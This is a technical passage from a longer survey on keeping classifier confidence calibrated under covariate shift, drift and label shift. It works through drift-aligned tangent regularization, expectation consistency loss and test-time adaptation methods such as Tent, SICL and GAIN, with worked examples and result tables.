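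The penalty works well only if the network can respond to differences between the scanners. If it processes images from both scanners exactly the same way, lowering confidence on images from the new scanner will also lower it on images from the old one. Training on images from both scanners may let the network learn to remove the difference in contrast.

The theorem by Dong and colleagues makes the best case more precise. Suppose each case in the second stage is a case from the first with a different appearance but the same true class probabilities. If the classifier gives both versions the same probabilities, then each confidence level still corresponds to the same true class frequencies, and calibration error stays the same. Equal averages are a weaker condition. If the developer has both versions of each case, as with simulated changes in contrast, a penalty on the change in confidence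 for each pair would be stricter:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(c(x_i') - c(x_i)\bigr)^2 \;\ge\; (m' - m)^2.$$

Here $x_i'$ is the altered version of $x_i$, and $m'$ and $m$ are the two averages. On the left side, increases in confidence for some cases can't offset decreases for others. However, simulated changes to labelled images preserve the labels, so the developer could train on the altered images and penalize the confidence gap directly. The label-free penalty is therefore most useful for real stages without labels.

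For those stages, the developer needs another reason to believe that accuracy is unchanged. Equal difficulty for a human reader is not enough, because a radiologist may read images from the new scanner as well as before while the network's accuracy drops to 0.65. Holding average confidence at 0.80 would then leave the network overconfident by 0.15. A labelled sample of 400 cases would be enough to detect a drop of that size but not one of 0.02 or 0.03.

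Keeping average confidence steady can also be wrong when the classifier improves. In the earlier label-shift example, correcting the probabilities for the new class share raises accuracy from 0.84 to 0.89. The corrected classifier is calibrated, so its average confidence must also rise by 0.05, and a drift penalty would penalize that rise.

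## Penalising sensitivity to drift or mismatch between domains

Two methods from 2026 train for stability without directly constraining average confidence. Landers's *drift-aligned tangent regularization* (DTR) makes a classifier's scores less sensitive to its inputs in the directions they are likely to move. Dong and colleagues' expectation consistency loss (ECL) lets average confidence change but tries to keep each confidence level tied to the same class frequencies.

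### How scores respond to moving inputs

The *Jacobian* of a classifier at an input $x$, written $J_f(x)$, is a table with one row per score and one column per input variable. Each entry is the rate at which that score changes with that variable. For example, if a two-class classifier has two input variables and the difference between its logits is $f(x) = 2x_1 + 4x_2$, then $J_f(x) = (2, 4)$ at every $x$.

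If $x_2$ drifts upwards by 0.1 a month, the score rises by 0.4 a month. If $x_1$ drifts by the same amount, the score rises by only 0.2. If $x_1$ rises by 0.2 while $x_2$ falls by 0.1, the score doesn't change, although the inputs have moved further than in either of the other cases. The effect of drift therefore depends on the product $J_f(X_t)\,\dot{X}_t$, where $\dot{X}_t$ is the velocity of the inputs at time $t$.

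In a two-class problem, the slope of confidence $c$ with respect to the gap between the logits is $c(1-c)$, which is never more than 1/4. A change of 0.4 in this gap can therefore change confidence by at most 0.1.

### The bound on changes in risk

Landers studies a frozen classifier's *risk* $r(t)$, its expected loss at time $t$. Its *volatility* is the variance of $r$ over a deployment of length $T$, with all times weighted equally. For example, if risk rises linearly from 0.2 to 0.5, the volatility is $0.3^2/12 = 0.0075$.

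The main theorem bounds volatility by the speed at which drift moves the scores:

$$\mathrm{Var}_U\bigl(r(U)\bigr) \le \frac{\beta^2 T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T E\bigl[\lVert J_f(X_t)\,\dot{X}_t \rVert^2\bigr]\,dt.$$

Here $U$ is a random time, uniform between 0 and $T$, and $\beta$ is a constant that depends on the loss. The proof has four steps:

1. The Poincaré inequality from calculus states that a function can only vary a lot over an interval if its slope is large somewhere. For risk, it gives $\mathrm{Var}_U(r(U)) \le \frac{T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T r'(t)^2\,dt$. In the straight-line example with $T = 1$, the right side is 0.0091, not far above the true 0.0075.
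2. Write $g(x)$ for the expected loss at input $x$. By the chain rule, $r'(t)$ is the average of $\nabla g(X_t)\cdot\dot{X}_t$ over the inputs.
3. The theorem assumes that the loss changes only because the scores do, so that $|\nabla g(X_t)\cdot\dot{X}_t| \le \beta\,\lVert J_f(X_t)\,\dot{X}_t\rVert$. For two-class cross-entropy, $\beta = 1$ suffices if the label probability stays constant along the path, because the slope of the loss with respect to the score is the difference between two probabilities.
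4. The square of an average is never more than the average of the squares. Applying this to $r'(t)$ and substituting the result into step 1 gives the theorem.

A small right side of the bound guarantees that the risk stays steady, but the risk can still be high. For example, the bound is zero for a classifier that ignores its input, so the training objective still needs the classification loss.

### The penalty and its directions

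Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be perpendicular unit vectors along which the developer expects the inputs to drift. DTR adds the squared slopes in those directions to the training loss:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\,E\bigl[\lVert J_f(X)V \rVert_F^2\bigr],$$

where the subscript $F$ means that the squares of all entries are added up. For the classifier with Jacobian $(2,4)$ and drift along $x_2$, the penalty before weighting is 16. An *isotropic* penalty, which treats all directions alike, would be $4 + 16 = 20$ and would also flatten the response to $x_1$, which isn't drifting.

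Concentrating on a few directions is risky if the estimate of them is incomplete. The *anisotropic* version therefore adds a second, usually weaker penalty on all other directions:

$$L = L_{\text{class}} + \lambda_\parallel\,E\bigl[\lVert J_f(X)V \rVert_F^2\bigr] + \lambda_\perp\,E\bigl[\lVert J_f(X)(I - VV^\top) \rVert_F^2\bigr].$$

Setting $\lambda_\perp$ to zero gives pure DTR, and equal weights give isotropic smoothing.

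To estimate the directions, Landers averages the inputs in each past stage, subtracts each average from the next, and uses a singular value decomposition to find the few directions that account for most of the movement. But stage averages also move for other reasons, such as a change in class proportions. If more patients have pneumonia in January, the average X-ray moves towards those of pneumonia patients, and a penalty in that direction would suppress the information the classifier needs.

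In an experiment that predicted carbon monoxide levels from gas sensors and weather readings, DTR's performance depended heavily on how Landers estimated drift. When he used all the input variables, DTR had a lower error than ordinary training in 4 of 10 runs with different random seeds. When he used only the sensors and first removed the direction most closely related to the target, DTR had a lower error in 9 of 10.

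### A synthetic test with a known direction

The synthetic test has two equally common classes, coded $S = -1$ and $S = +1$, and two inputs:

$$x_1 \sim N(1.05\,S,\; 0.90^2), \qquad x_2 \sim N(1.25\,S + \delta(t),\; 0.55^2).$$

The first input is a stable signal. The second separates the classes better at the start, but its offset $\delta(t)$ grows from 0 to about 0.84 between $t = 0$ and $t = 1$, with two periods of rapid movement.

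Two extreme classifiers illustrate the trade-off. One uses only $x_2$ and has learned the exact class probabilities at $t = 0$, so its accuracy and average confidence both start at 0.988. By $t = 1$, its accuracy has fallen to 0.885 but its average confidence only to 0.955, so it is overconfident by 0.07. The other uses only $x_1$, and its accuracy and average confidence both stay at 0.878 throughout, but at $t = 0$ it is 11 percentage points less accurate than the first.

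Landers trained small networks with 20 random seeds, using the true drift direction for DTR. The table gives averages over three penalty weights (0.01, 0.03 and 0.08). Directional energy is the mean squared slope in the drift direction.

| Training | Volatility | Directional energy | Loss at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00325 | 41.5 | 0.189 |
| Isotropic penalty | 0.000432 | 2.17 | 0.172 |
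| DTR | 0.000239 | 1.85 | 0.136 |

DTR reduced volatility by 93%, but isotropic smoothing reduced it by 87%, so smoothing of any kind would have produced most of this gain. The direction of smoothing made more difference to the final loss, which fell by 28% with DTR and 9% with the isotropic penalty. For a weight of 0.03 alone, Landers reports losses of 0.131 with DTR and 0.165 with the isotropic penalty in *Frozen Deployment Under Drift*, the DTR project page.

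Rotating the assumed direction by 20° multiplied volatility by 1.39 and final loss by 1.18, but both remained far below their levels under ordinary training. When the assumed direction was perpendicular to the true one, volatility was 29.6 times as high as with the correct direction, and most of the benefit was lost.

### Three years of gas-sensor data

A public dataset from an array of 16 gas sensors offers a more realistic test, because the sensors aged over the three years in which researchers recorded ten batches of measurements. The network has to identify one of five gases from 128 inputs, eight features from each sensor. Landers trained it on batches 1 and 2 (1,610 measurements), chose settings on batches 3 to 5 (1,944), and tested the frozen network on batches 6 to 10 (8,523).

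He estimated the drift directions from only the first five batches. Because gas concentrations also varied, he first regressed each feature on gas type and concentration and kept the residuals. The differences between the mean residuals of consecutive batches gave four directions in the 128-dimensional feature space. He applied the penalty to the logits after subtracting their mean, since adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities.

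The table shows averages over ten seeds for the five deployment batches. Cross-entropy and accuracy give each gas equal weight. Of the two mixed versions, one uses the penalty weights with the lowest average loss on the validation batches, and the other uses those with the lowest volatility among settings with at least 90% validation accuracy.

| Training ($\lambda_\perp$, $\lambda_\parallel$) | Cross-entropy | Volatility | Cross-entropy, last batch | Accuracy |
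|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (0, 0) | 2.151 | 0.646 | 3.010 | 57.6% |
| Pure DTR (0, 1) | 1.244 | 0.340 | 1.950 | 68.0% |
| Isotropic (1, 1) | 1.267 | 0.021 | 1.139 | 50.3% |
| Mixed, lowest loss (0.003, 3) | 0.987 | 0.179 | 1.493 | 66.0% |
| Mixed, lowest volatility (0.3, 10) | 0.968 | 0.043 | 1.085 | 60.0% |

Isotropic smoothing produced the steadiest but least accurate network. It reduced volatility by 97%, but its accuracy was 7 points below that of ordinary training. Pure DTR was the most accurate. Adding a very weak penalty in the other directions lowered its cross-entropy and volatility for all ten seeds but reduced its accuracy by 2 points.

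Landers reports neither average confidence nor ECE, but the cross-entropy gives some evidence about calibration. Giving each of the five gases a probability of 0.2 gives a cross-entropy of $\log 5 = 1.61$, and a perfectly calibrated classifier can't do worse than that on an equal mix of the gases. The ordinary network reached 2.15 even though it was right more than half the time, so it must have given very low probabilities to the correct gas in many of its errors. Pure DTR was also above 1.61 in the last batch. The mixed versions stayed below it, which is consistent with better calibration but does not prove it.

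Two comparisons support the choice of directions. Landers repeated the experiment with ten random sets of four directions, and the average cross-entropy was 2.117, hardly better than with no penalty. With only the first of the chosen directions, cross-entropy was 2.158, and it fell to 1.452, 1.330 and 1.244 with two, three and four.

Even so, accuracy on the validation batches did not predict accuracy in deployment well. The version chosen for low volatility was at least 90% accurate on those batches but only 60% accurate afterwards. The gas acetaldehyde remained especially difficult to recognize. The version chosen for low loss recognized 7.3% of its samples, and the version chosen for low volatility recognized 37.2%. Estimating the directions also required early batches with known gases and concentrations, which a laboratory can arrange more easily than a hospital.

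Estimating the directions before deployment had mixed results in two regression tasks. On air quality, the estimated directions captured 91% of the later movement of the stage averages, but DTR had lower volatility than ordinary training for only 4 of 10 seeds. On electricity use in the Moroccan city of Tetouan, DTR had both lower error and lower volatility for 8 of 10 seeds, but a random pair of directions did about as well.

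The same slopes can serve as a warning signal without labels. For each new stage, Landers multiplies the squared distance the average input has moved by the mean squared slope in that direction. Averaged over two or three stages, this score had a rank correlation of 0.31 to 0.35 with the size of the next change in error on both regression tasks, which is weak but stronger than the correlation for distance alone.

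### Changes in label probability along the path

The penalty controls only the change in risk that comes from changes in the scores. If the inputs move to a region where one class is more common, the expected loss changes even if the scores don't.

For a two-class problem with one input, let $\eta(x)$ be the true probability of the positive class and $p(x)$ the classifier's estimate. The rate of change of the expected cross-entropy is

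$$\bigl(p(x) - \eta(x)\bigr)\,f'(x)\,\dot{x} \;-\; \eta'(x)\,f(x)\,\dot{x}.$$

DTR can shrink the first term by reducing the slope $f'(x)$. The second term, the *remainder*, depends on the slope of the true probability, which no training penalty can change. If $q_t$ is the absolute value of the remainder at time $t$, the steps of the earlier proof now give

$$\mathrm{Var}_U\bigl(r(U)\bigr) \le \frac{T}{\pi^2}\int_0^T E\Bigl[\bigl(\beta\,\lVert J_f(X_t)\,\dot{X}_t\rVert + q_t\bigr)^2\Bigr]\,dt.$$

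Landers tested this with an input that moves from 0 to 2 and a true log-odds of $1 + cx$. When $c = 0$, the label probability is constant, and DTR reduced volatility from 0.0092 to $6 \times 10^{-8}$. When $c = 2$, the score was still almost flat, but volatility was 0.0055. In all 400 DTR runs with $c$ above zero, volatility exceeded the bound that omits the remainder but stayed within the bound that includes it.

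Suppose a perfectly flat classifier always gives the positive class a probability of 0.73, which is correct at the start. With $c = 2$, the true probability rises to 0.99 by the end. The classifier's average confidence stays constant, but its confidence gap goes from 0 to −0.26. Its risk has a volatility of 0.0052, close to the figure Landers measured.

In this example the classifier becomes underconfident because the inputs drift towards easier cases. Drift in the opposite direction would make it overconfident, and again the miscalibration could not be detected from its confidence. When the remainder is large, Landers recommends more labels, a richer model or adaptation. Estimating the remainder also requires labels, since it depends on the true probability.

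### When a confidence level keeps its meaning

Dong and colleagues instead start by asking when a confidence of 0.8 means the same thing before and after covariate shift. Their method differs from the calibration method of almost the same name that Clarté, Loureiro and colleagues introduced in *Expectation consistency for calibration of neural networks*.

Consider two groups of patients who all receive a confidence of 0.8. The prediction is right for 90% of group 1 and 60% of group 2. In the source data, two thirds of these patients belong to group 1, so the accuracy at this confidence is

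$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times 0.9 + \tfrac{1}{3}\times 0.6 = 0.8,$$

and the classifier is calibrated. In the target data, only one third belong to group 1. Accuracy at the same confidence is now 0.7, although the chance of a correct prediction has not changed for any patient.

In general, let $w$ and $w'$ be the shares of group 1 at this confidence before and after the shift, and let $q_1$ and $q_2$ be the two groups' accuracies. The change in accuracy is

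$$\bigl[w'q_1 + (1-w')q_2\bigr] - \bigl[wq_1 + (1-w)q_2\bigr] = (w'-w)(q_1-q_2).$$

This is zero if and only if the mix at that confidence stays the same or the two groups are equally accurate. With many groups, or a continuous input, the law of total probability gives the same result for average accuracy at each confidence level:

$$P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid c) = E\bigl[P(Y=\hat{Y} \mid X) \mid c\bigr].$$

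Covariate shift does not change the probability inside the average, so the left side stays the same if and only if the average over the inputs at that confidence stays the same. This is the *expectation consistency condition* for top-label calibration. Class-wise and canonical calibration have corresponding conditions.

The condition is much weaker than requiring the two input distributions to match. For example, the number of patients with a confidence of 0.8 can double, as long as the predictions for these patients are right equally often on average. The condition also suggests a better classifier for the two groups, one that gives group 1 a confidence of 0.9 and group 2 a confidence of 0.6. This classifier would be calibrated for any mix of the groups, and its average confidence and accuracy would both fall from 0.8 to 0.7 after the shift.

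The condition also preserves any calibration errors in the source, as in the earlier example of the mirrored bell curves. Dong and colleagues therefore need the classifier to be well calibrated on the source, which is usually easier because labels are available there.

### The loss and its results

The earlier loss formula compares average estimated class probabilities at similar levels of confidence. For top-label calibration, the extra output layer, or head, estimates only the chance that the classifier's prediction is correct. In the example, that estimate would average 0.8 in the source and 0.7 in the target, a difference of 0.1. If 40% of target patients had confidence near 0.8, this confidence level would add 0.04 to the loss.

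Sorting inputs into bins has no useful gradient, since a small change in confidence usually leaves an input in the same bin. Dong and colleagues use soft bins instead. Each input belongs partly to every bin, with a weight that shrinks as its confidence $c_i$ moves away from the centre $a_b$ of bin $b$:

$$\omega_{ib} = \frac{\exp\bigl(-(c_i-a_b)^2/\tau\bigr)}{\sum_k \exp\bigl(-(c_i-a_k)^2/\tau\bigr)},$$

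where $\tau$ sets how soft the bins are. The weight of the whole loss follows from the ratio of the two losses so far, so that cross-entropy and ECL contribute about equally.

Most earlier methods for this problem use *importance weighting*, which weights each source example by the ratio of its density in the target to its density in the source. These weights can become extreme. If the source and target are normal distributions with means of −0.5 and +0.5 and a standard deviation of 1, the weight is $e^x$, so a source example at $x = 3$ counts as much as about 20 examples at $x = 0$. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) adds that such methods use the target inputs only to train a classifier that separates source from target, and then calibrate on source data.

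Dong and colleagues tested ECL on digits, PACS and ImageNet-Sketch. In each test, one type of image served as the unlabelled target and the others as the labelled source. The table gives top-label ECE in per cent for some of the 24 combinations of target and network, averaged over ten runs. DRL trains for robustness to distribution shift, and PseudoCal makes artificial target examples by blending images. The last column gives the ECE achievable by calibrating with target labels.

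| Target and network | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | DRL | PseudoCal | ECL | With target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST), LeNet-5 | 27.3 | 27.7 | 22.3 | 9.1 | 8.5 | 0.3 |
| House numbers (SVHN), LeNet-5 | 61.9 | 61.3 | 23.7 | 52.4 | 21.5 | 1.0 |
| House numbers (SVHN), DenseNet-40 | 80.8 | 77.2 | 42.0 | 64.7 | 38.4 | 0.9 |
| PACS photographs, ResNet-50 | 22.3 | 20.9 | 9.0 | 7.3 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
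| PACS cartoons, Wide-ResNet-50 | 25.4 | 25.2 | 8.4 | 16.2 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| ImageNet sketches, ViT-L | 55.8 | 53.7 | 27.1 | 15.7 | 12.9 | 1.5 |

ECL had the lowest error in nearly all the combinations, but it beat the next best method by more than one point only on house numbers and ImageNet sketches. Its main advantage seems to be consistency. PseudoCal did poorly on house numbers and DRL on ImageNet sketches, while ECL at least matched the better of the two on both. Accuracy changed little, by between −1.5 and +2.1 points.

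Large errors remained under the strongest shifts. If the DenseNet-40 was overconfident at every confidence level, an ECE of 80.8% means it classified at most 19% of the house numbers correctly. ECL halved its calibration error and lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point. Even with perfect calibration, the model would have been wrong on four out of five inputs, though its low confidence would have made this clear.

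The class-wise results were similar. For the LeNet-5 on house numbers, class-wise error fell from 15.8% to 5.9%, compared with 12.7% for PseudoCal.

In three examples, Dong and colleagues report source ECEs of 1.5%, 3.8% and 1.5% to show that the source is easier to calibrate than the target. Each figure and its standard deviation are identical to those they give for the same network on the target when target labels are available, so one of the two sets may be a copying error. In six tests with top-label calibration, the special procedure for small batches changed ECE by only 0.4 points at most compared with computing the loss directly on each batch, and in one test it made ECE slightly worse.

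The extra head shares the classifier's internal features and source labels. If it reproduced the classifier's confidence, its average at each confidence level would be the same in source and target, and the loss would be zero however bad the calibration. The loss can be useful only if the head distinguishes between inputs that receive the same confidence from the classifier, such as the two groups of patients above. The good results suggest that it often does, but sketches and house numbers look so different from the source images that its estimates for them are largely extrapolation.

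### From one target domain to a sequence

ECL handles one target at a time. For a sequence, the natural extension compares every later stage with the labelled first stage:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \sum_{t=2}^{T}\sum_b w_{b,t}\,\bigl\lVert q_b^{(1)} - q_b^{(t)}\bigr\rVert,$$

where $q_b^{(t)}$ is the average estimate at confidence level $b$ in stage $t$ and $w_{b,t}$ is the share of that stage's inputs at that level. Comparing each stage only with the previous one would let slow changes build up, as with the successive drift penalty.

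The extension needs unlabelled inputs from every stage, but inputs from future stages become available only during deployment. Each new stage would therefore require more training, which also changes the classifier's confidence on earlier stages. The developer would have to keep inputs from those earlier stages and include them in the new training.

Each stage must also contain enough inputs at each confidence level. Dong and colleagues prove that the number needed is proportional to the number of bins divided by the square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes four times as many inputs. If a later stage contains many predictions at a confidence that hardly occurs in the first stage, the first stage provides no reliable average for comparison. The label probability for a given input must also stay the same across all stages, which is harder to defend over longer periods.

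A result in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) shows what such an extension could achieve. The paper calls a two-class classifier *invariant* if each score corresponds to the same class frequency in every environment (for example, every hospital). It proves that a single recalibration can then calibrate such a classifier in all the environments without increasing its mean squared error in any of them. If ECL made a classifier invariant across a whole sequence, labels from the first stage would be enough to calibrate every stage.

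Wald and colleagues also examine when calibration extends to unseen environments. A classifier calibrated in each of several environments is also calibrated on any mixture of them, so one calibrated on weekday data and on weekend data stays calibrated on a full week. Extending calibration to environments outside these mixtures requires stronger assumptions.

They study *spurious* features, whose relation to the label changes between environments, such as the marks that technicians put on X-rays. For a linear classifier with normally distributed inputs, they prove that calibration in enough environments forces the weights of all spurious features to zero. The classifier is then calibrated in every new environment of the same kind. The number of environments must be more than twice the number of spurious features, so 50 spurious features require more than 100 environments. The environments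 must also differ in sufficiently varied ways.

Wald and colleagues propose training deep networks, which the theorem does not cover, with a penalty on calibration error across the labelled environments. In their experiments on four real-world datasets, training or adjusting models for calibration in several environments improved performance in unseen ones. Because this approach uses labels from every training stage, it can correct changes in label probability that ECL cannot detect. A developer who already has several labelled stages therefore has less reason to rely on ECL.

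### Where the two methods differ

DTR and ECL need different data and can fail for different reasons:

| | DTR | ECL |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Labelled training data and an estimate of future drift directions | Labelled source data and unlabelled target inputs |
| Assumption about the shift | A case keeps its label probability as its inputs move | The same input has the same label probability in both domains |
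| What training holds steady | Scores along the expected directions | The class frequency behind each confidence level |
| Main causes of failure | Wrong or missing directions, drift along a useful signal, a large remainder | Poor estimates from the extra head, poor source calibration, label or concept shift |

The difference in assumptions matters most. In the earlier example of two equally common classes with bell curves at −1 and +1, if all values of $x$ rise by 1, the curves move to 0 and +2. A classifier that was perfectly calibrated before the shift, and is not changed, then has an average confidence of 0.86.

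The rise could come from a faulty sensor or from a change in the population, and the unlabelled inputs would be identical. If the sensor is faulty, each case keeps its label but its reading moves, so accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.74 and the classifier is overconfident by 0.12. If the population has changed and the label probability at each value of $x$ stays the same, accuracy is 0.86 and the confidence is correct.

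ECL assumes that the population has changed, so it would leave the faulty sensor's overconfidence uncorrected, as with fog in the earlier example. DTR is designed for the faulty sensor, but here the only input that separates the classes is the one that drifts. A strong penalty would therefore stabilize the scores by removing the information in them. The penalty would help only if the classifier had a second, stable input to rely on, as in Landers's synthetic test.

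For a uniform movement like this one, both assumptions hold only if the label probability doesn't vary along the direction of drift. The distinction is less clear for images. Dong and colleagues give X-rays from a hospital with different equipment as an example of covariate shift. This is reasonable if each image shows which machine produced it, because images from the two machines then never coincide, and each image can have its own fixed label probability. A few overlapping sensor readings don't show which domain they came from.

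The methods also fit different points in a deployment. A developer can apply DTR before release if past stages show how the inputs usually drift, for instance as a sensor ages. The developer can apply ECL only once inputs from the new domain exist, but doesn't need to predict the direction of the change. A hospital that knows it will replace its scanner next year, but doesn't know how the new images will look, could use ECL once the first unlabelled images arrive.

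## Updating the classifier or its calibration during deployment

Once a classifier is in use, its operator can leave it alone, recalibrate it or change the classifier itself. The choice depends mainly on whether labels arrive. Without labels, an update has to rely on the inputs and the classifier's own predictions, and can easily raise confidence in wrong predictions. When labels are available, the operator can correct confidence directly, but the correction is always based on data from an earlier stage of the shift.

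### How entropy minimization raises confidence

Test-time adaptation updates a classifier on unlabelled inputs as they arrive. A widely used method, Tent, computes the average entropy of the predictions in each batch and takes a gradient step to reduce it. This step changes only the scale and offset parameters in the network's normalization layers. The reasoning is that networks tend to be more accurate where they are more certain, so making them more certain on new inputs may also make them more accurate.

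This is the entropy penalty from training with its sign reversed. Suppose a two-class network has confidence $p$ in its prediction, with the two logits $d$ apart. If a gradient step of size $\eta$ acts directly on this difference, it changes $d$ by

$$\eta\, d\, p(1-p),$$

which is positive for right and wrong predictions alike. With labels, a cross-entropy step on cases with accuracy $a$ would change $d$ by $\eta(a-p)$ on average. If confidence is 0.80 and accuracy 0.60, entropy minimization widens the difference by $0.22\eta$, while training on labels would narrow it by $0.20\eta$. With $\eta = 0.1$, about 80 steps of entropy minimization would raise confidence from 0.80 to 0.95 without changing a single prediction. In a real network the inputs share parameters, so a step can also change some predictions, and this is how adaptation can improve accuracy.

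Entropy is also zero if the network assigns every input to the same class with a confidence of 1. *Ranked Entropy Minimization for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Han, Na and Hwang, 2025) reports this collapse when Tent was run on a series of image corruptions. Accuracy fell sharply at the third corruption, and the predictions converged on one class. A low learning rate makes collapse less likely but slows adaptation.

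Training on the network's own predicted labels carries the same risk. In the same study, one such method had an error of 45.2% on the first corruption of ImageNet photographs, compared with 53.0% for the frozen network. Its error rose to 93.8% by the tenth corruption and 99.9% by the twelfth, the same as always guessing one of the 1,000 classes. If such a network is also fully confident, its confidence gap is close to +1.

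Nam, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation*, measured how updating a classifier affects its calibration when the data distribution stays fixed. They ran Tent on CIFAR-10 images with a single corruption, Gaussian noise. Calibration error rose steadily to about three times the initial network's, because the updates alone made the network increasingly overconfident.

That comparison is between the start and end of adaptation, and an adapted network can still be better calibrated than one that never adapts. *Contrastive Residual Energy Test-time Adaptation* (Han, Yang and Kim, 2026) compared several methods on the most severe corruptions of three image sets. The table gives ECE in per cent.

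| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | TinyImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 10.2 | 17.7 | 16.2 |
| New normalization statistics only | 4.9 | 8.3 | 13.7 |
| Tent | 5.5 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Their method, CRETTA | 4.2 | 8.0 | 13.5 |

Most of Tent's improvement comes from updating the batch normalization statistics, as the second row shows. Batch normalization rescales each internal feature with a mean and standard deviation stored from training. Replacing these with the current batch's values removes part of the shift without minimizing entropy. Tent makes the same replacement and also takes steps to minimize entropy, which improve accuracy further but make calibration slightly worse.

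CRETTA uses *energy* instead of entropy. It computes an input's energy from all its logits, with larger logits giving lower energy, and trains the network to lower the energy of new inputs relative to that of stored training inputs. The operator has to keep some training data for this comparison, but about 1% of the original set was enough. Each training step is smaller the further the energy difference has already moved in the intended direction.

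Entropy minimization also interferes with monitoring. When its updates raise the classifier's average confidence, any accuracy estimate based on that average becomes too optimistic.

### Replacing the confidence of an adapting classifier

A temperature fitted before release suits neither the new data nor the updated network. Nam and colleagues instead replace the network's confidence with a measure of how well each prediction survives changes in the image's appearance. They call the method *style invariance as a correctness likelihood* (SICL), and it works in three steps:

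1. It takes the features from the network's first layer and adds random noise to the mean and standard deviation of each channel. This changes properties such as contrast while largely preserving the shapes in the image. The share of 20 such variants that keep the original prediction is the provisional confidence.
2. It makes a second set of variants by disturbing the pattern within each channel, which damages the content, and computes the share that still keep the original prediction.
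3. It multiplies the provisional confidence by 1 minus the second share.

If the prediction stays the same for 18 of 20 style variants and changes for 18 of 20 content variants, the confidence is $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. The third step guards against collapse, in which the network gives every input the same class. A collapsed network would keep its prediction in all 40 variants, so its confidence would be $1 \times 0 = 0$.

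Nam and colleagues tested SICL with five adaptation methods and three network architectures, on data streams with a single corruption and on streams that switched between corruptions at irregular intervals. SICL had the lowest ECE in 63 of 72 settings. The table shows ECE in per cent, averaged over the combinations of network and adaptation method. Dropout here means averaging predictions made with random parts of the network switched off.

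| Stream | Images | Temperature scaling | Dropout | PseudoCal | SICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One corruption | CIFAR-10-C | 21.9 | 13.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| One corruption | CIFAR-100-C | 13.8 | 12.8 | 13.5 | 6.8 |
| One corruption | ImageNet-C | 17.4 | 16.7 | 14.8 | 10.7 |
| Changing | CIFAR-10-C | 18.3 | 15.9 | 15.4 | 7.1 |
| Changing | CIFAR-100-C | 44.4 | 12.4 | 19.5 | 5.5 |
| Changing | ImageNet-C | 15.4 | 14.9 | 10.9 | 8.4 |

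The reported average reduction of 13 points includes comparisons with some very weak alternatives. Compared with the best alternative on each line, the reduction is 2.5 to 8.3 points. Some of the figures also look like copying errors. On ImageNet-C, for example, temperature scaling has exactly the same ECE in both kinds of stream for 10 of the 12 combinations, although the accuracies differ.

SICL changes only the reported confidence, so the network can still drift or collapse. It also shares the weakness that Kalita and Singh found in consistency scores, since a wrong prediction can be as stable as a right one. SICL can also make confidence too low when there are few classes. In a two-class problem, an image with ruined content would still get its original class about half the time by chance, and the third step would then cut even a correct confidence of 1 to about 0.5. Such chance agreement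 is rarer in the test sets, which had between 10 and 1,000 classes.

### Correcting the outputs of a frozen network

The updates can also leave the network's parameters alone. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Correction Helps*, keep the network frozen and maintain running statistics on the features of past inputs in each predicted class. For a new input, their method, GAIN, derives a second set of class probabilities $q$ from these statistics and blends it with the frozen network's probabilities $s$:

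$$p_k \propto s_k^{\,1-\lambda}\, q_k^{\,\lambda}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ is 0 if the frozen prediction should be kept and 1 if the correction should replace it. For example, if the frozen network gives two classes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, the correction based on the statistics gives 0.2 and 0.8, and $\lambda = 0.5$, the result is 0.38 and 0.62.

GAIN chooses $\lambda$ separately for each input. It computes a more cautious version of $q$ that allows for uncertainty in the class statistics, and picks the blend with the lowest expected log loss under that cautious version. With two classes, the blended probability equals the cautious probability whenever the latter lies between $s$ and $q$. In the example, a cautious probability of 0.7 for the second class would give $\lambda = 0.70$ and a final probability of 0.7.

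The main test ran one network through 15 severe corruptions of ImageNet without a reset. The table shows averages in per cent for some of the methods. Han, Na and Hwang proposed REM, which uses partly masked images, to prevent collapse.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen network | 44.2 | 5.4 |
| Tent | 49.0 | 12.8 |
| REM | 60.8 | 8.5 |
| DOTA | 57.2 | 38.2 |
| ROID | 60.8 | 60.7 |
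| GAIN | 61.9 | 6.0 |

Here Tent's ECE was more than double the frozen network's. If the frozen and adapted networks were both overconfident throughout, Tent raised average confidence by 12 points and accuracy by 5. The network was a vision transformer, which normally has no stored batch statistics to replace. This may explain why Tent did not improve calibration as it had on the CIFAR images.

ROID's high ECE has a different cause, underconfidence. On brightened images its accuracy was 78.7% and its ECE 78.3%. Overconfidence could account for at most 21.3 points of that error, the gap between its accuracy and 100%, so the probabilities it assigned to its predicted classes must have been close to zero. This may only reflect how the method scales its outputs, in which case recalibration could correct much of the error.

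GAIN's calibration was also steadier than the frozen network's. The frozen network's ECE was 2.3% on snow and 17.4% on fog, while GAIN's was 4.9% and 5.4%. Over ten passes through all the corruptions, GAIN's accuracy rose from 61.9% to about 62.5%, and its ECE stayed near 6.5%. Always using the full correction, instead of choosing $\lambda$ for each input, gave a lower accuracy of 58.6% and a higher ECE of 11.2%. GAIN's ECE was also higher with one image at a time (11.4%) than with batches of 16 (6.3%).

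GAIN could perform poorly outside such benchmarks because it lowers the prior probability of classes it has already predicted often, to keep its errors from reinforcing themselves. This adjustment suits a stream with balanced classes. In a winter outbreak of pneumonia, however, the disease is more common, so its prior probability should rise.

### Tracking class proportions without labels

If only the class proportions change, the operator can estimate the new proportions from unlabelled data and apply the label-shift formula. Consider again the clinic where a finding appears in 90% of patients with a disease and 30% of those without it. If 42% of new patients have the finding, the estimated disease rate is

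$$\frac{0.42 - 0.30}{0.90 - 0.30} = 0.20.$$

This estimate has a standard error of 0.04 with 400 patients and 0.004 with 40,000. But if the finding actually appears in 35% of patients without the disease, the true rate is 0.13, and adding more patients will not bring the estimate closer to it.

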